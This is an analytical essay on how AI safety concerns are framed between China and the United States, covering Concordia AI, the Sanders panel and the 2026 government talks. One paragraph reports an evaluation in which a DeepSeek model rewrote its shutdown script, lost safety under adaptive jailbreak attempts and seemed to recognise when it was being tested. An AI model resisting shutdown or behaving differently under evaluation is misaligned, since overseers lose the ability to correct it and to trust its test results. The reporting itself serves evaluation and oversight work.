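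His best example is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. Chinese companies and industry associations had known about the danger for some time without offering a concrete fix, and in November 2025 Xi promised to deepen open-source cooperation with the world. Colville's conclusion that a U-turn was impossible now looks slightly too strong. In autumn 2026 Concordia AI reported a staged release of one leading model, GLM-5.3, and new Chinese export controls on AI, though it described the controls as "not the end of open weight".

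Labenz offers a less cynical explanation of the same policy. Chinese rules apply to the service a company offers, not to the underlying model, and officials seem confident they could get a dangerous model taken down inside China by pressuring cloud providers. No other government has that power, so the release would be permanent everywhere else. A foreign speaker could present this to a Chinese audience as a shared problem without accusing anyone of bad faith, particularly since a biological weapon made abroad could still harm people in China.

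Colville's criticism fits the *Nature* article better than it fits Concordia AI. He disputed none of Concordia AI's figures, and the organisation had itself reported the laboratories' missing tests in 2024. But he is right about emphasis, because someone who reads only the reports' summaries will remember the growth in papers and the signed declarations. His distinction between scientists and government also bears directly on the premise, because 28 research groups could all be sincere and still have no say over what DeepSeek releases.

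### Who pays Concordia AI

Concordia AI does not appear to have replied to Colville directly. In the 2024 edition, it responded to general doubts about its independence by disclosing that no government or political group funds it, but that it has received consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. It described this as a potential conflict of interest but said none of the fees were related to the report.

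An organisation in its position has few other sources of money. Foreign nonprofits can work in China only through a registered office or a Chinese partner, and since 2023 the Charity Law has stated that charitable work upholds the leadership of the Communist Party. In an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, cited by EconoTimes, Nick Corvino wrote that independent safety researchers have "basically no money" and that commercial safety providers depend on customers willing to pay.

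One such customer in November 2026 was DeepSeek, which commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), an evaluation of its own model. The two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome, and DeepSeek had no right to review, revise or veto the findings. These terms address the most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator may still want repeat business from the client.

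The evaluation does not seem to have favoured the model. The model's dangerous abilities were below those of the best models in all five areas tested, and its safety had improved considerably since the previous version. But without added guardrails, it rewrote the script meant to shut it down in 40% of the relevant cases, compared with 12% when guardrails were added. When testers kept adapting their attempts to get round its safeguards, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. The guardrails raised the scores by 18 to 47 points, but people who download an open-weight model can run it without them. Concordia AI warned that the model often seemed to recognise when it was being tested, including on the shutdown test, so the 40% figure should be interpreted with caution.

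Colville had asked for this kind of measurement, and a Chinese developer paid for it. It is only one evaluation, while SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. But it suggests that a trusted local organisation can publicly criticise a Chinese model when it does so in technical terms.

### Where the concern came from

"Not a Western import" can mean that the concern began in China or that Chinese people hold it now. Concern about frontier risks largely did not begin in China. Tse himself said in 2019 that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the Asilomar principles, AI guidelines from a 2017 conference in California, had influenced Chinese thinkers.

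More recent ideas have travelled the same way. In October 2023 and March 2024, leading scientists met at the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The conveners included two Western researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and two Chinese ones, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. The participants recommended spending at least a third of AI research budgets on safety and governance. According to Zhou, Ng and Tse, the idea of a minimum share had been essentially absent from Chinese discussion until then. Zhang and others, including the investor Kai-Fu Lee, soon backed minimum shares of funding or staff for safety, usually between 10% and 20%.

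Institutions have followed foreign models too. In February 2025, during the Paris AI summit, leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) described as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. A Carnegie Endowment study of the Association (2025) describes how Chinese policy entrepreneurs, people who push an idea until a government adopts it, took up ideas from abroad. The Association's name is adapted somewhat for each audience. The English name puts safety before development, while the Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, puts development first and calls the body a research network.

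Labenz found the borrowing most striking in the research. Chinese papers on whether models can copy themselves, or behave differently when they detect a test, closely resemble Western work on the same questions. When Tsinghua University opened an AI safety hub in July 2026, speakers said they wanted to be like Constellation in Berkeley and the London Initiative for Safe AI. One large Chinese technology company had set up an AI agent to read American discussion of AI safety and report on it daily.

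An idea that began abroad can become Chinese, as Marxism did when the Chinese Communist Party made it its founding doctrine. For a speaker in Beijing, it matters more whether people there now defend concern about AI safety on their own account, and some prominent people do. In late 2023 Gao Wen, a computer scientist who had briefed Xi on AI in 2018, warned of the "extinction of humanity" in newspapers run by the Central Party School and the Party's Publicity Department. In July 2025 the Association hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at the World AI Conference, where the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned about chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. Since then the concern has appeared in Xi's speeches and the Party's theory journal.

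The Chinese version of the concern also leaves out parts of the Western one. A professor who had published extensively on AI safety told Labenz that colleagues do not share estimates of the chance of doom over lunch, and that *AI 2027*, a well-known American scenario of AI catastrophe, was "too political" to read. The field instead uses the "45-degree line" of Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Lab, who argued in 2024 that safety and capability should rise at the same rate. Chinese researchers largely accept that their models are still below the line, meaning that safety lags behind capability.

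Labenz kept asking about a distinctively Chinese philosophy of alignment but found no sign of one. Another professor said that his generation probably knew less about traditional thought than any other in Chinese history, because they were all engineers. This is a problem for Todd and Tse's advice to quote Mozi, since a Chinese engineer may find Zhou's graph more familiar than a philosopher from 400 BCE.

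The largest omission is slowing AI development. In September 2026, when several American AI leaders called for a slower pace, China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering" and state media called it a "Cold War playbook" (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). That same month, Xi said in Washington that AI must stay under human control. CNA, a Singaporean broadcaster, reported that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable, which would explain how they hold both positions. A foreigner who tells them that loss of control is a shared concern can expect them to agree, but they probably wouldn't agree to a pause.

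## Leaving out the China threat: what it gains and what it costs

*AI 2027* has had many Chinese readers, although a Chinese professor told Labenz that the American scenario was "too political" to read. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026), an AI Frontiers commentary by a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that threads about it on Zhihu, a large question-and-answer site, drew nearly 200,000 views. Threads about "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay on the risks of advanced AI by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, drew nearly 280,000. The commentary is the closest thing to a test of the first premise, that Chinese audiences discount or block a message that sounds foreign or hostile.

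The fellow collected 61 articles and posts from mainland Chinese media about four American essays. Two of these were Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness", which calls for an AI Manhattan Project to keep the United States dominant, and "Superintelligence Strategy" by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, which argues that states may deter each other from building superintelligent AI. Competition between the United States and China is central to all four, so none follows the rule of thumb. Amodei supports export controls on chips and warns that the Chinese Communist Party has a clear path to an "AI-enabled totalitarian nightmare".

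Chinese writers took the essays seriously anyway. In 85% of the sources, they reported the argument without taking a position. AI Era, a WeChat account with millions of followers, summarised Amodei's essay the day after it appeared and called him "gentle and elegant". The Paper, a state-backed news outlet, covered both his essay and *AI 2027*.

The sources picked up the passages about China less often. Only 43% mentioned competition between the US and China, mostly in passing. The share was 60% for *AI 2027*, whose plot is mostly about the race, but 18%, or about four articles, for Amodei's essay. A headhunting firm's translation changed "CCP" to "large state entities". Wall Street News, a prominent financial outlet, translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but dropped the paragraph that singled out the CCP as a threat. It kept his general discussion of how authoritarian governments might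 misuse AI.

AI Frontiers attributes the cuts mostly to individual editors, because the original essays are freely accessible in China and some writers discussed the China passages openly. The editors may have been censoring themselves or may have thought their readers cared more about technology than geopolitics.

The first premise combines two claims, and this study's results differ for each. Foreign origin did little harm. Passages hostile to China mostly disappeared, but the essays around them survived, so an American who includes such a passage may still keep her Chinese readers because a Chinese editor may remove it. She then has no say over what else the editor cuts, and anyone who looks up the original will find the passage.

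All four essays contained threat language, so the study can't show whether they would have done better without it. "Superintelligence Strategy", which is mostly about deterrence, attracted only six articles, but editors may have passed over it as much because the subject bored them as because it worried them. We also can't tell from a neutral article whether its readers changed their minds. "Situational Awareness" got a second wave of coverage because its author's hedge fund had made good returns, which has little to do with concern about safety.

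The study also contains almost nothing about officials. The only state-affiliated interest came from The Paper and one state-backed think tank. AI Frontiers cites Matt Sheehan's research on how Chinese academics and journalists bring foreign debates into regulation. This makes influence on officials plausible, but nobody has traced whether these essays had that effect.

### The case for leaving it out

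Threat language can also do damage in the United States. In an August 2025 op-ed in *Time*, "China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U ...", Tse argued against a view he considered common in Washington, that China doesn't care about AI safety and so American caution would only give up the U.S. lead. Tse thought this view helped justify a "reckless race to the bottom".

As evidence, Tse listed what China had done. Xi had chaired a Politburo study session where AI's risks were called "unprecedented", and the national emergency plan now listed AI safety alongside pandemics and cyberattacks. Regulators required safety assessments before release and had recently removed more than 3,500 non-compliant AI products. China had issued more national AI standards in six months than in the previous three years. Tse also quoted Ding Xuexiang, a senior Chinese official, who had said at Davos that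 a driver can't accelerate with confidence unless the brakes work.

Tse described the American argument accurately. In June 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). That September, President Trump resisted calls to slow AI development, arguing that a slowdown would help China catch up (Sedensky 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). He might have resisted those calls even without a Chinese rival.

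The list is weaker as evidence about frontier risks. The pre-release assessments follow the standards Colville described, which put political content first, so they are poor evidence of concern about loss of control. The op-ed also addresses only the claim that China doesn't care about safety, but a government that cares a great deal about safety can still use AI against its rivals.

### The case for naming it

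Daniel Remler, who worked on AI policy at the State Department, wrote *Red Lines* (2026) for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He accepts that some risks come with any capable AI system that lacks safeguards, but argues that the most significant ones come from a party-state that "does not tolerate independent power centers" and treats AI as a tool of statecraft.

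He sorts the risks into three domains. The "kinetic" domain covers military uses, cyberattacks and biological weapons. The "cognitive" domain covers censorship, surveillance, influence campaigns and espionage, and the "economic-technological" domain covers industrial dominance and foreign dependence on Chinese systems. Harm can reach the United States because the Party uses a system directly, or because Chinese models spread around the world at low cost, along with their weaknesses. He argues that no Chinese company has the legal basis or political freedom to refuse when the Party asks for help, and a 2017 law obliges all organisations to assist intelligence work.

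Remler complains that Western AI researchers have focused on American models and given Chinese developers "a free pass". When he wrote, the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, and he wanted one within 72 hours of every release. His complaint is fair, because if nobody names Chinese AI as a danger, governments may not pay anyone to test it, and people who care about misuse need those tests too. But Remler doesn't want policy built on an "AI race", because he thinks measuring who is ahead distracts from asking what a given system can already do.

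He goes too far when he writes that China's governance framework "is not about safety in the Western sense". He quotes "challenges to existing social order" and "supply chain safety" as examples of the safety risks in version 2.0 of the TC260 framework. Both are there, but the same version made preventing loss of control part of a principle. His objection to Chinese officials leaving "AI safety" undefined for foreigners is stronger, and Colville made a similar objection. It also applies to Tse's 3,500 products.

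### Speaking to both audiences

One organisation could probably satisfy both Tse's readers and Remler's on test results, because a safety researcher could present the same results unchanged in Beijing or Washington. Remler reports that agents built on DeepSeek's models are 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. Concordia AI's own evaluation of a later DeepSeek model was also unflattering.

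Concordia AI could not publish Remler's account of the Party's motives and go on advising Chinese regulators. Its silence on the subject isn't dishonest, but it isn't evidence either way, so an American official shouldn't conclude from it that the organisation has looked for a threat and found none. Telling Americans that China takes "AI safety" seriously while telling Chinese officials that their existing rules already address the danger would mislead both audiences, though it is tempting because it would please them.

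A phrase that helps a speaker in Beijing can count against them in Washington, even if they are consistent. Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, wrote in China Daily in 2022 against "the building of exclusive groups" and in favour of "a shared future for mankind powered by AI", both of which are standard Chinese policy language. In 2026 an American lobby group cited the article as evidence that he was a mouthpiece for the Chinese state.

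### The Sanders panel

Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a discussion of AI's "existential threat" at the US Capitol on 29 April 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026) describes a livestream of about 75 minutes with Max Tegmark of MIT and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. Zeng and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University joined online. Xue called the idea of an AI race between the two countries "an inaccurate narrative" and proposed "safe zones" for cooperation. *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), from Tsinghua's institute for AI governance (I-AIIG), reported that the speakers had described a "shared global challenge".

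This is a very clear example of shared-concern framing, and it was well received in China. According to AI Frontiers, a prominent commentary carried by several sites stressed Sanders's fears and his idea of a treaty like the Cold War nuclear agreements.

In Washington, Bessent accused Sanders of "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI". He compared this to asking Hugo Chávez, Venezuela's late socialist president, for economic advice (Domino Theory's *Report Alleges Chinese Influence Behind the AI Data Center Pushback*). The investor Marc Andreessen also objected. Sanders answered that if Trump could meet with Xi, scientists from the two countries could meet too (Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026)).

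Three weeks later, the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026) called the panel the "culmination of an influence campaign". The institute campaigns for American leadership in computing infrastructure, and Sanders had introduced a bill in March to halt new AI data centres, so it had an obvious interest in discrediting him. The report lists articles in Chinese state media, an American network of nonprofits with a pro-Beijing funder, and grants from foreign billionaires to environmental groups. It does not show that anyone behind these arranged or paid for the invitations to Xue and Zeng.

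BPI is careless with some details. It states that Xue criticised chip controls on Chinese state television "less than three months before" the panel, but it dates the interview to February 2025, more than fourteen months before the panel. Its account of his position is more reliable. Xue is a counsellor of China's State Council and chairs a national expert committee on AI governance. An American audience deserves to know that, and critics have less to expose if the host announces it at the start.

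The panel shows that the approach can do political damage in Washington, though it's hard to say how much of the damage came from the message. Bessent's joke about Chávez was aimed at Sanders's socialism, and a conservative senator with the same guests might have faced less criticism. But hostility to China is common in Congress. In June the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee called America the "superhero" and China the "supervillain" of the AI contest, according to an article on Senator Jim Banks's website. Some Democrats used similar arguments against Sanders's data-centre bill, which Senator John Fetterman called "China First".

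### Which subjects are safe to share

An American official can want cooperation and still worry about what China will learn from it. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) discusses this worry, starting with a Cold War precedent. The United States shared permissive action links, which guard nuclear weapons against unauthorised use, with the Soviet Union because it was safer if Soviet weapons had them too. It refused to share them with Pakistan because American policymakers feared that better control would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness.

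AI safety techniques raise the same difficulty. Training a model on human ratings can steer it toward free speech or toward Party ideology. A test of whether a model can hack may also help someone train it to hack. Research into a model's inner workings has occasionally produced ideas for more efficient models, which would help Chinese developers who are short of chips. RAND acknowledges that Chinese researchers would probably discover most of this themselves, but thinks even a few months' lead could matter.

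RAND therefore prefers to start with risk management, "red lines", incident reporting and the running of safety institutes. It thinks the United States could learn from China on incident reporting, which all three of China's AI regulations at the time required in some form. Tse raised similar subjects at Seoul, so the cautious American list and the Chinese one overlap a good deal.

The two sides can still understand the same sentence differently. Tse quoted Ding's remark about brakes and acceleration to reassure Americans that China values safety. But RAND worries that better brakes would let Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously". An American security official who reads the op-ed may find the quotation alarming.

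RAND calls China a competitor throughout but still recommends talking to it. This poses a problem for the fourth premise, that naming China as the adversary does more harm than good. Saying plainly that China is a rival may make the case for cooperation credible to an American official.

### The government talks of 2026

The United States and China began discussing AI "guardrails" at the Beijing summit in May 2026. They planned a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026). Graylin later thought this kind of misuse had the best prospects for cooperation. Bessent attributed China's interest to the United States being ahead in AI.

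By September Bessent sounded rather like Tse. He told Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, that he was "open to discussions on avoiding shared risks". After meeting Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York that weekend, Bessent asked for "a shared vision of common goals and common threats" and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security.

Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September and agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would count. The White House announced that both sides would call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported the same agreement but used "artificial intelligence"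 throughout, and the agreement survived this difference in wording.

At their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, the leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent's account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Military AI is among the subjects that Concordia AI's reports exclude and that Tse set aside in 2019, yet the two presidents were able to agree on it, at least in general terms.

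The rivalry continued throughout. In July Bessent threatened sanctions against Chinese companies for training their models on the outputs of American ones (Semafor's *US could sanction top Chinese AI models* (2026)). Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened chip restrictions again. At the summit, Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)). Afterward, Bessent talked about "dangerous" Chinese models.

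Too much else had changed to credit the agreements to the softer language of September. The Hugging Face break-in had made an incident channel easier to justify, and Beijing was already worried about how well the best models could hack.

Both governments had their own reasons to talk. Former American officials argued in July that safety talks would give Washington insight into China's progress and weaknesses (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). China's Commerce Ministry said the New York discussion of AI was part of the trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), so AI was discussed alongside tariffs. The new wording may have followed from these interests, since officials usually speak more politely once they have decided to negotiate.

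The talks also don't prove that threat language is harmless. Bessent used it before, during and after the negotiations and still got his agreements, but he was also negotiating tariffs and could threaten Chinese companies with sanctions. He Lifeng had to meet him regardless of what Bessent had posted about Sanders's guests in April, whereas officials in Beijing don't have to meet a foreign safety researcher.
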